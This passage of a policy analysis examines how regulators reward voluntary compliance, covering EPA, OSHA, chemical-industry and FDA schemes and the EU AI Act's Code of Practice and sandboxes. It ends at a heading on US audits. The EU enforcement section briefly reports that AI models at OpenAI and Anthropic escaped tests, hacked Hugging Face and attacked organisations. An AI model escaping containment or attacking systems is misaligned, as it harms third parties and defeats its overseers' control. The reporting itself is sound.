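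Excluding the profit from the discount also discourages some companies from confessing. A company that cares only about money will stay silent if its chance of being caught is below 25 per cent, because the expected penalty is then less than the $100,000 it would pay for confessing. If the company found the violation by chance, the threshold is about 44 per cent. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a company that confesses would pay no more than the expected penalty, which is $40,000 at a 10 per cent chance of detection. But it would then keep at least $60,000 of its profit from the delay. When detection is this unlikely, no discount can both persuade the company to confess and make the violation unprofitable. To achieve both, the EPA would have to inspect more often or raise the full penalty.

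The discount works much better for violations that save a company almost nothing. If a company gained $1,000 by failing to file a form and faces a gravity-based penalty of $30,000, it will lose less on average by confessing whenever its chance of being caught is above about 3 per cent.

### Who reports violations

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that most of the violations companies disclosed were minor, and more often concerned reporting than emissions. Consistent with this, the EPA said in 2000 that it had never refused the discount because a violation caused serious harm or danger, although the EPA may have been lenient. Minor disclosures can still be useful, since a missing form may conceal emissions that the regulator needs to know about.

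By the same arithmetic, companies should confess more often when they expect an inspection. Short and Toffel tested this in *Turning Themselves In*, the forerunner of their 2008 article, by assembling a comprehensive dataset on use of the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. In a 1995 survey that the EPA cites, more than 90 per cent of the companies that carried out audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

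*Corporate self policing and the environment* reached a different conclusion, finding no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but had been found in violation. Regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so the comparison group probably contained an unusually large number of inspected companies, which would make any effect of inspections on disclosure hard to detect. It would be more informative to compare the companies that disclosed violations with those whose violations were never disclosed or discovered, but no list of the latter exists.

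### Whether companies that report then improve

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated disclosure of a violation as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources away from companies that disclosed. On average, companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators still took a risk, since a company might disclose a small violation to keep inspectors away from a large one.

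The effect of disclosure programmes is hard to measure because companies choose whether to disclose. Those that pay for audits and report what they find may already have decided to clean up. This selection problem affects every voluntary programme and can bias the results in either direction. Suppose half the plants in an industry are careful and commit two violations a year, while the rest commit six. If only the careful plants join a programme that does nothing, members will still have four fewer violations a year than non-members. If only the careless plants join, and the programme cuts their violations from six to five, members will still look worse than non-members. Tracking each plant over time removes some of this bias, but not if plants join when they are already improving.

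In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence that accidental toxic releases and similar abnormal events declined at self-policing facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at facilities with a history of problems. This suggests that a disclosure was a useful signal mainly when it came from a company the regulator already had reason to trust. In later work, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, they found that close observation by regulators did more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

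### Performance Track

In June 2000 the EPA launched the National Environmental Performance Track, which rewarded facilities for good performance rather than for reporting their own violations. To join, a facility needed a record of complying with the law and a system for managing its effects on the environment. It also had to work with its local community and set three-year goals for improvements beyond what the law required. In return, the EPA publicly recognised it, made it a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some administrative rules. According to RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, the EPA also promised members a more open and collaborative relationship with their regulators.

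*Performance Track Gets Great Results*, an EPA web page, reported more than 400 members and more than 1,500 commitments, or roughly four each. Members chose their own commitments, so the total is a poor measure of how much pollution the programme prevented.

EPA officials repeatedly claimed that Performance Track's rewards attracted the country's top environmental performers and led them to make significant gains. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) examined who had joined this and other voluntary EPA programmes, and could not show that Performance Track's members were top performers. The members' most distinctive trait was their readiness to engage with government and community groups.

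The entry rules help to explain this. A badge identifies clean plants only if they can earn it for less than dirty plants can. Community meetings cost a dirty plant about as much as a clean one, and cost either of them little if it already employs people to do that work. The programme therefore selected partly for community outreach. Its rewards were also too small to pay for major changes to a plant's operations, and the EPA could not offer much more without exempting members from the law. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the programme was a poor substitute for conventional regulation.

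RAND was more favourable: it judged that the programme had mixed success but encouraged the EPA to keep looking for new approaches to complement regulation. By then the programme had closed. Lisa Jackson, the EPA's new head, ended it by memorandum in March 2009, according to an opinion column in Common Dreams (2009).

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set up its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982. Sites that join are exempt from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Unlike most inducements, this exemption reduces a cheating firm's chance of being caught. In the example at the start, halving that chance made cheating more profitable than honest conduct.

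OSHA therefore relied on other checks. An applicant needed a comprehensive safety system that had been running for at least a year, no wilful violations in the past three years, and injury and illness rates below its industry's average for at least one of the three most recent years. Three to five people visited the site for about four days. A site admitted to the top tier, called Star, sent OSHA its injury rates every year and had another visit every three to five years.

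The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested these checks in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It examined a representative sample of 184 sites' files, and the records of all 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Its main findings were:

- For 35 per cent of the sampled sites with data available, the injury rates that the site reported differed from those OSHA noted on its visits. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7.
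- Before almost 80 per cent of visits, OSHA's regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so they could not properly verify the rates.
- In 2007, 12 per cent of sites had a three-year average injury or illness rate above their industry's. One reported 10.0 against an industry average of 2.4.
- After the deaths, 17 of the 30 sites stayed in the programme until their next scheduled visit. One of them had three separate fatal accidents. Another site kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

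These 32 deaths in under six years amount to roughly one a year for every 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally, so they don't show that VPP sites were unusually dangerous. Nor does the lower rate show that VPP saved lives, because sites had to report low injury rates to join and their mix of industries was different. The same problem undermines OSHA's favourite evidence, that members' injury rates were about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. It had commissioned a study from Gallup, but only 34 per cent of sites completed the questionnaire, and nobody checked their answers.

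Tying the benefit to reported injuries also gave sites a reason to report fewer. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. Aviation's reporting system creates the opposite incentive, because a pilot can get a penalty waived only by filing a report.

OSHA had its own reason not to examine sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs too closely, because it gave its regions annual targets for new members. The number of sites grew from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and GAO warned that this growth took staff away from enforcing the rules at other workplaces. In August 2009, OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to tighten their oversight of the programs (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

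### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could not waive government inspections. The industry's main trade association created it in 1989, after public trust in chemical companies had collapsed. The 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and damaged every chemical company's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

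King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the EPA and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

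Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest these companies had more to gain from the protection membership gave their reputations. Larger companies and those with well-known names also joined more often, presumably because the industry's bad image could hurt them more.

Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, even after King and Lenox adjusted for how dirty each company was at the start. When King and Lenox compared each company or plant with its own record, to remove lasting differences between them, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which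 would make them look dirtier at the start. The study did not measure other aims of the code, such as preparing for accidents.

Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it might have made anyway.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which had a regulator's sanctions behind it. The chemical industry later moved somewhat closer to INPO's model. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and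 on clear, impartial checks on whether members comply.

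## Medicine: extra market exclusivity for testing drugs in children

American drug law rewards companies for testing medicines in children. The reward is much larger than what the EPA's Performance Track offered, and is worth hundreds of millions of dollars on some drugs. Since 1997, a company that completes the studies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for has been able to keep cheaper copies of its drug off the market for six more months. Since 2003, the law has also required some of these studies.

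### Why companies tested drugs only in adults

The FDA approves a drug for the uses the company has tested, but doctors can prescribe it to anyone. Companies could therefore sell drugs for children without testing them in children. Such testing was also expensive and ethically awkward, and companies struggled to find enough sick children for a trial, as Judge Henry Kennedy (2002) explains in *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*.

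According to the FDA's *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision* (2001), a report to Congress, 71 per cent of new drugs from 1991 to 1994 had no labelling for children. Doctors often guessed at a dose by scaling down the adult one. But a child's body handles many drugs differently, so a dose scaled by weight can be useless or dangerous. Other doctors chose properly tested drugs that were older and less effective. The FDA's largely voluntary measures in the early 1990s had little effect on labels.

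### From the FDA's request to the award

Suppose the last patent on a blood-pressure drug expires on 1 January 2030. The company can earn the extra six months as follows:

1. The FDA decides that studying the drug in children may benefit their health. It sends the company a written request that specifies the condition, the number and design of the studies, and how many children to enrol.
2. The company can refuse. If it accepts, it runs the studies and sends the FDA the results by an agreed date.
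3. The FDA checks that the studies meet the terms of the request.
4. If they do, the FDA holds back generic copies until 1 July 2030.

Companies often start the process themselves. By August 2010 the FDA had issued 394 written requests, 320 of them linked to a company's proposal, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*.

The company gets the six months even if the drug turns out not to work in children. Knowledge Ecology International's *Letter to FDA on the Cost to the Public* criticises this, but a reward only for good results would discourage companies from testing drugs they expected to fail. Bad results can also be the most useful. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) covers 59 drugs whose makers submitted studies between 2002 and 2004. The studies led to label changes for 20 drugs,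 12 of which had proved ineffective in children. Studies of antidepressants, most of them done for this reward, led FDA advisers to recommend a warning about suicidal thinking in young patients. Without the reward, a company would have little commercial reason to pay for a study that might produce such a warning.

### The court case and the 2003 law

The FDA doubted that a reward would be enough. In August 1997, three months before Congress created the reward, it proposed to make testing compulsory, and it issued the final Pediatric Rule in December 1998. The rule required companies to test every new drug in children, and some drugs already on sale, unless the FDA granted a waiver. A company that refused risked fines and, in rare cases, the loss of its drug's approval.

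Two advocacy groups that oppose heavy regulation and an association of doctors sued. In October 2002 Kennedy struck down the rule because Congress had never given the FDA the power to make it. One of his reasons was that Congress had considered compulsory testing and chosen an "incentive scheme" instead, so the FDA could not add a "command and control approach" of its own. CancerNetwork's *Federal Court Invalidates FDA's Pediatric Rule* reports that he said the rule "may well be a better policy tool" but that its wisdom was not the issue. Lawmakers who want a reward to supplement a duty should therefore say so, because a court may otherwise decide that they meant the reward to replace it.

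Congress did so in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA), which gave the FDA the power to require studies and left the reward in place. The two cover different ground:

| | Reward | Duty under PREA |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs covered | New or old, if some patent or other exclusivity remains | New drugs, and new uses or forms of existing ones, if relevant to children |
| Uses covered | Any use the FDA asks about | Only the use for which the company seeks approval |
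| Main gap | Drugs with no protection left or low sales | Drugs for rare diseases other than cancer, which are exempt |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | No, unless the FDA grants a waiver |

The same study can earn the reward and fulfil the duty to test. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* counts 273 studies completed between September 2007 and June 2010. Companies did 51 under the reward scheme alone, 151 under the duty alone and 71 under both. So 58 per cent of the studies done under the reward scheme were also compulsory, though the reward may still have made companies do them sooner or more thoroughly.

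### Late studies

Companies often miss PREA's deadlines. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) tracks the studies that the FDA required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 54 by the original deadline and 68 late, and had not finished the other 100. Ten years after approval, only about half the drugs had any new information for children on their labels.

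Weak penalties are only part of the reason studies run late, because trials in children are difficult and the FDA grants most requests for more time. PREA ruled out fines. A company that missed its deadline went on a public list, and the FDA could declare its drug "misbranded" but could not withdraw its approval on that ground, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Dark Side of PREA* (2026). A law that President Trump signed in February 2026 allows enforcement against companies that miss their obligations and have not shown due diligence, according to MichBio's *Give Kids a Chance*. It is too early to know whether this will speed up the studies.

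The reward has a firmer deadline, because a company must earn it before the drug's existing protection runs out. But that protection can last more than a decade after the drug goes on sale, and the extra six months are added at the end of it however early the company finishes testing the drug in children. The company therefore has reason to wait until it knows how well the drug sells. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) examined four cancer drugs that earned the reward, all between 11 and 13 years after approval.

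### What the six months were worth

Li and colleagues chose nine of the 59 drugs, one from each of nine areas of medicine. They used databases of trial contracts and prices to estimate what the studies cost, then checked their estimates with the companies. To value the reward, they took six months of sales and subtracted discounts, variable costs and tax. A drug that sells $1 billion a year would bring in $500 million in six months, or $450 million after discounts. Half of that would cover variable costs, and tax would reduce the remaining $225 million to about $158 million. They then adjusted for the time until the patent expired.

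The median cost of the studies for a drug was $12.3 million before tax, and the median net benefit to the company was $134.3 million. The net benefit ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Five of the nine drugs show how little the reward had to do with the cost (amounts are in millions of dollars, after tax):

| What the drug treats | Cost of studies | Value of six months | Net benefit | Net benefit if the reward were three months |
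|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 6.9 | 514.8 | 507.9 | 250.5 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6.2 | 140.4 | 134.3 | 64.0 |
| Attention deficit disorder | 30.1 | 99.7 | 69.6 | 19.7 |
| High blood pressure | 10.4 | 51.3 | 40.9 | 15.3 |
| Bacterial infection | 13.2 | 4.3 | −8.9 | −11.1 |

The studies of the reflux drug cost about half as much as those of the antibiotic, but the reward for them was worth 120 times as much. The antibiotic's maker still ran its studies. It may have expected higher sales, or valued the resulting approval for use in children, which the calculation leaves out.

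These figures overstate what a typical company gained. Five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of all 59. The median drug among the 59 sold $181 million a year. By the same method, and assuming median study costs, its maker would have gained about $18 million before the adjustment for time.

The method also counts all sales during the six months as a gain, although a brand would keep some customers even with generic competition. Sarpatwari and colleagues assume that a brand loses 55 per cent of its customers in the first six months after generics arrive. Applying that share to the nine drugs cuts the median net benefit to about $71 million, which is still more than five times the median cost of the studies.

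Later awards were also generous. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants* summarises a 2018 study by Sinha and colleagues of drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. The median net return was $176 million, with a quarter of drugs below $47 million and a quarter above $404 million. For the four cancer drugs, the extra revenue ranged from $42 million to $741 million, while the studies cost an average of $39 million per drug.

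### What children gained and who paid

The FDA's 2001 report called the reward more effective than any earlier measure at producing studies and useful prescribing information for children. By the end of 2006, the reward had led to new labelling for 122 drugs, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested, Government Approved*. Li and colleagues report that about a third of the label changes revealed an important difference between children and adults in dosing, safety or effectiveness. More than 600 products now have new information for children, according to a later FDA update, but that total includes products studied under PREA.

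The reward did little for some drugs that children needed. Of the ten drugs that doctors most often prescribed to children without adequate labelling in 1994, six had no patent or exclusivity left to extend, and by 2001 nobody had studied any of them under the scheme. Newborns also missed out, because researchers often have to finish studies in older children first. In 2002 Congress created a public fund, with $200 million for the first year, to pay others for studies that companies had declined to do.

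Patients, insurers and government health programmes fund the reward by paying brand-name prices for six more months. In its 2001 report, the FDA expected this to add less than half of one per cent to the country's drug bill, but warned that the effect on elderly and uninsured patients could be significant. Critics object that buyers pay far more than the studies cost. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the government might fund the studies directly.

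Defenders reply that companies would not have done the studies without the reward. *Measuring the Patient Health, Societal and Economic Benefits* estimates the gross benefit of the research that the reward encouraged at about $360 billion, but how much of that to credit to the reward depends on how much research would have happened anyway. Before 1997, companies had neither a duty to do such studies nor a reward for doing them, and they did very few. This supports the defenders, but it shows only that companies needed some inducement. A company that netted $508 million from studies costing $7 million would surely have done them for less. The defenders' argument also weakened in 2003, when many of the studies became compulsory. Congress nevertheless kept the reward at six months, and in 2012 it made both the reward and the requirement permanent.

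### How large should the reward be?

A company will do a voluntary study if the reward exceeds the cost, so the reward only needs to be slightly more than the cost. Six months of exclusivity is worth more the better a drug sells, but higher sales don't make the trial more expensive or necessarily make its results more useful to children. A shared testing service for AI models could have the opposite problem, because it might be worth least to the largest developers.

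Changing the length of the reward doesn't fix this. A three-month reward would still have overpaid the reflux drug's maker by about $250 million, and would have made the antibiotic an even worse prospect. Li and colleagues warn that a shorter reward could discourage companies from studying drugs with small profit margins. None of the other eight drugs in their sample would have become unprofitable at three months, but the sample contains few drugs with low sales. A longer reward would help some of those drugs, but would make the payments for best-sellers even larger.

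Congress could instead tie the reward to the cost of the studies. After tax, the studies of all nine drugs cost about $127 million, and the six months of exclusivity were worth about $1.6 billion. Paying each company twice its costs would have cost about $255 million and made even the antibiotic profitable. But companies would then have a reason to inflate their costs, and the FDA would have to audit those costs. Congress would also have to fund the payments from the federal budget, whereas most of the cost of exclusivity is spread across everyone who buys the drug. In 1979 the Treasury refused to pay for interest on bank reserves, which suggests how hard it can be to fund an inducement openly.

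Under a separate programme, a company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease gets a voucher for faster FDA review of a different drug. It can also sell the voucher to another company. Vouchers have often sold for between $100 million and $200 million, according to Polsinelli's *New FDA Drug Reforms* (2026). Because the voucher's value doesn't depend on the original drug's sales, it can make a drug with few patients worth developing. But the voucher is worth the same whether the work cost $10 million or $150 million. A careful study that finds a drug doesn't work can earn the six months of exclusivity but not a voucher.

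## European Union: easier proof of compliance and supervised testing

The European Union mostly offers to make compliance easier for AI developers. None of its benefits is as lucrative as a drug company's six months without generic competition. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice gets a recognised way to prove that it meets its duties under the AI Act. In a regulatory sandbox, a company can test a product under a regulator's supervision without risking a fine under the Act, as long as it follows the agreed plan in good faith.

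### What signing the Code of Practice gives

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

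The Act leaves much of the detail open. For example, Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but doesn't define "adequate" (activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the text). The Code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

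The European Commission promised signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Its *General FAQ* and the Act give the details. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

| | Company that signs | Company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All of them | All of them |
| Proof of compliance | Shows that it follows the Code | Uses other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's |
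| Supervision | The AI Office mainly checks whether it keeps to the Code | May get more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Gaps in its measures before August 2026 | The AI Office assumed good faith | No such promise |
| Size of any fine | The Commission must take its commitments into account | No Code commitments to count |

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. The EU can only partly reserve this benefit for signatories, because a company can follow the Code without signing it. A company that refuses to sign may still have to compare its own measures with the Code. The promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith gave them little, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before 2 August 2026.

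The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. With the earlier example's values for p and q, a fine of that size would deter breaches worth up to €264 million, compared with $440,000 for the $1 million fine in the American states.

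Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments "made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether those commitments should reduce the fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. That seems likely for a company that tried to keep its commitments, but less likely for one that signed the Code and ignored it.

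A discount just for signing the Code would weaken deterrence. The EPA's discount goes to companies that find, report and correct a violation, but a company can sign the Code and still hide a breach. In the earlier example with a fine of 1.46, a discount of more than about 30 per cent would make cheating profitable. Lighter supervision of signatories could have a similar effect, as it did in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. However, the Code's commitments are specific, so the AI Office can identify a broken commitment more easily than a breach of a broad legal duty.

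Signatories can also withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's FAQ, which gives no procedure for removing a company that breaks its commitments. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version.

### No presumption of conformity

Under Article 55, a provider gets a presumption of conformity only by complying with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unless the regulator can show otherwise, it must then assume that the provider has met its obligations. Signing the Code does not create this presumption.

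If a signatory runs every test in the Code but misses a dangerous capability, it can cite the Code as evidence that its testing was adequate. The Commission can still conclude that it breached Article 55. If the signatory had followed a harmonised standard covering the same duty, the Commission would have to start by assuming that it had complied.

Some lawyers have blurred this difference. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, tells clients that joining the Code should give them "a presumption of compliance". But according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, the Code states in its objectives that following it does not guarantee compliance.

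The stronger protection was not yet available in February 2026, when the standards bodies were working mainly on other parts of the Act. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards arrive.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic signed too. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed only 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, but these six were still among them. Google signed despite its complaint that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

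Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Code would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations. Both positions have some merit. The Code can't legally extend the Act, but a signatory commits itself to particular measures where the Act requires only adequate ones. This makes it harder for the signatory to argue later that a cheaper measure would have been enough.

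The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that had not signed by January 2026. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi.

Most leading Western developers joined a voluntary scheme. Their joining is weak evidence that the benefits made them safer, because the Act's duties applied to them anyway and regulators could not fine them until a year after they signed.

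### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month to send its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

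It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request made under Article 91. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer.

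Signing the Code did not keep companies off the first list. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had written to the largest companies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Meta was the only large Western developer that had signed no part of the Code. A company could stay off the other list without signing, because the reported criteria were failing to publish summaries and failing to talk to the AI Office.

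The two companies under closest scrutiny are both signatories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a breach or a fine.

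Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Having signed the Code helps neither company here, because the Code is a way to prove compliance with duties and does not determine when they apply.

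The Commission would have questioned any developer about incidents this serious, so it may still be treating signatories more gently in routine matters. A fair test would compare Meta with similar companies that signed, but outsiders can't do this while the Commission keeps confidential whom it questioned and what they answered.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The Act also requires every EU country to set up a regulatory sandbox. Sandboxes are mainly for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses borrowers or job applicants, and small companies get priority. They offer frontier developers little for now.

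Suppose a start-up wants to sell software that screens job applicants. Article 57 works like this:

1. The start-up applies to the national authority, and the two agree on a plan for testing the software for a limited time before it goes on sale.
2. The authority supervises the tests and gives guidance on the risks, for example on whether the software is biased against women.
3. If the tests reveal a significant risk that the start-up can't reduce, the authority can stop them, and it must then inform the AI Office.
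4. At the end, the start-up gets an exit report on what it did, the results and the lessons. The bodies that assess the product must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent".

If the start-up follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't receive an administrative fine under the AI Act for a breach during the tests. The authority may still find that the start-up broke the law, much as the FAA can find a pilot in violation and waive the penalty. The start-up also remains liable to third parties, so an applicant harmed by the software could sue. Data protection, equality and consumer law still apply.

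Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that these terms will attract enough companies. A sandbox relaxes hardly any rules, and its exit report gives no presumption of conformity. A company that applies harmonised standards gets that presumption without letting a regulator watch its tests, showing trade secrets to officials who may be dealing with its competitors, or revealing how far it is from complying.

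Companies can also get help elsewhere. The Commission runs a free advice desk, and private firms sell supervised testing that doesn't involve a regulator. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence that larger companies would rather rely on their own lawyers and testers. These objections are weaker for a start-up that can't afford expert advice and could benefit from the regulator's free guidance.

Ahern wrote before most of the sandboxes existed, so could not measure demand for them except in Spain, where 44 applicants competed for 12 places in a pilot. That suggests real interest, at least while places are few, but it doesn't show that participants ended up with safer products.

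Ahern discusses a proposal to give companies a presumption of conformity when they leave the sandbox. This would make the sandbox more attractive and avoid repeating work, but a short test might then make a product look safer than it is. Companies could also choose to test in the most lenient country. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance for harm to third parties, which would protect the public without reducing companies' responsibility.

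The national sandboxes were originally due by 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, written when negotiators reached a provisional deal, gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also introduced new sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes one from the original proposal, an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office would run from 2028.

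The Omnibus also postponed other parts of the Act. For example, some organisations will not have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies have less reason to seek help with duties still a year away.

### Cheaper compliance or stronger enforcement

Christoph argues that Europe's influence depends more on making its rules the cheapest way for a developer to show that it can be trusted than on its prohibitions. A developer that sells worldwide might otherwise have to prepare a different safety report for each government. If the EU asked for a standard summary of each evaluation, including the version tested, the testers' access and their methods, a regulator in Tokyo could decide whether to accept the same results.

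He recommends a common reporting format, minimum conditions for outside evaluators, technical standards that match those used abroad, and a shared classification of incidents. He acknowledges that qualified evaluators are scarce and that countries with their own AI ambitions may prefer their own rules even if those rules cost more.

In the model from the first section, the cost of compliance (C), unlike V, appears in both conditions. Halving it from 0.20 to 0.10 would make participation more attractive and reduce the smallest sufficient fine from about 1.02 to 0.80. But the fine falls only if the saving is on work that a cheating developer would skip, such as thorough testing or better security. Cheaper paperwork would save cheating and honest developers the same amount, since both have to file reports, so the saving cancels out of the compliance condition.

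The Code's benefits to developers are mostly lower paperwork costs. Some of Christoph's proposals might also reduce the cost of testing, through shared methods and more evaluators.

One argument for relying on enforcement is that the Act binds Meta as much as the companies that signed the Code. A developer that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million people has to follow its rules with or without the Code. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. Better checks would raise p, but it is not clear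 that the Code's benefits would.

Enforcement creates political conflict that easier compliance avoids. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. If developers think the Commission will back down, they will take the 3 per cent fine less seriously. Incidents are also hard to detect, even for the developers. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some from the press, and developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

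## United States: legal protection and uniform rules in return for audits

American lawmakers have considered two benefits that could be worth much more to AI developers than the EU's simpler paperwork. One is an advantage in court for developers that pass an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or approves to check how developers control their risks. The other is preemption, through a single federal law that would displace state rules and require audits. By December 2026, California had reduced the first benefit to very little, and a co-author of the leading bill in Congress planned to remove most of the second.

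### Certification in exchange for protection in court

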